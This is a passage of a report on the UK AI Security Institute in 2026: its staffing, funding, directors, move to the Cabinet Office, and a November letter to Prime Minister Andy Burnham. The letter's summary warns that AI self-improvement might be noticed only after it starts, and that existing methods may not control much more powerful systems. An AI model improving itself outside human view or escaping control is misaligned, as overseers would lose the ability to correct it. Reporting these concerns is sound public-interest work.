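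Beaumont's 2025 review lacked these figures, but they leave the total number of staff unclear. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in May, though that figure probably covered only technical staff. Japan's institute had put the British total at about 200. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announced the hiring of one of the institute's strategists, described growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff". The New York Times also reported that the institute had £360 million of government money, enough to last more than five years at the current rate.

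The web page may be partly out of date. It named a director who took over in August but still placed the institute in the technology department, which ministers had decided in July to break up. Spread over three years, the further £120 million that ministers pledged in October would add £40 million a year, or about 60%. They also allocated £165 million to a separate biosecurity initiative, including a new laboratory, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). techUK, a trade association, had lobbied for more money for the institute and called it one of Britain's most credible contributions to AI internationally. Its members may also prefer a well-funded tester without legal powers to a regulator with them.

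The new director, Henry de Zoete, is a technology entrepreneur who advised the prime minister on AI and helped set up the institute. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that he replaced Beaumont, who returned to GCHQ. De Zoete is at least the third director since November 2024. There was more continuity below him. Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, had worked for the taskforce before it became an institute. Hogarth remained chair, and Leung became vice-chair. Chris Summerfield and Pawan Mudigonda, formerly of Google DeepMind, jointly directed research.

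Hogarth was worried about the July reorganisation's effect on staff and warned that civil servants leave when faced with random restructuring, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists no new duties or powers for the institute in its move to the Cabinet Office.

The institute's work was nevertheless expanding. It had started by measuring what models could do, and was now also advising companies on how to build them. On 12 October it published the technical practices it thought AI developers most urgently needed to adopt. At the end of November, according to 10 Downing Street, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked it to prepare international standards and opened its expertise to other countries.

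### A letter in place of a review

By 25 November 2026 the institute had not published a review of the year or a second Trends Report. Neither was late, since the 2025 editions came out in the week before Christmas. The closest thing to a general statement from its leaders was *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), made public on 30 November.

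They described dangers rather than achievements, warning that companies were already using AI to build the next generation of models and that signs of AI improving itself without people might appear only after the process had begun. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that existing methods could control much more powerful systems, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which summarised a Politico report. The institute has spent years studying those methods.

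The letter is some of the best public evidence that the institute has influenced a minister, because it is dated and Burnham's approach to AI visibly changed around that time. When he took office in July, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times. In the week of the letter, he took personal charge of AI and announced a cabinet committee on it. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quoted both the Financial Times and the journalist Tom Ough, who thought both the letter and the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been needed to make Burnham act.
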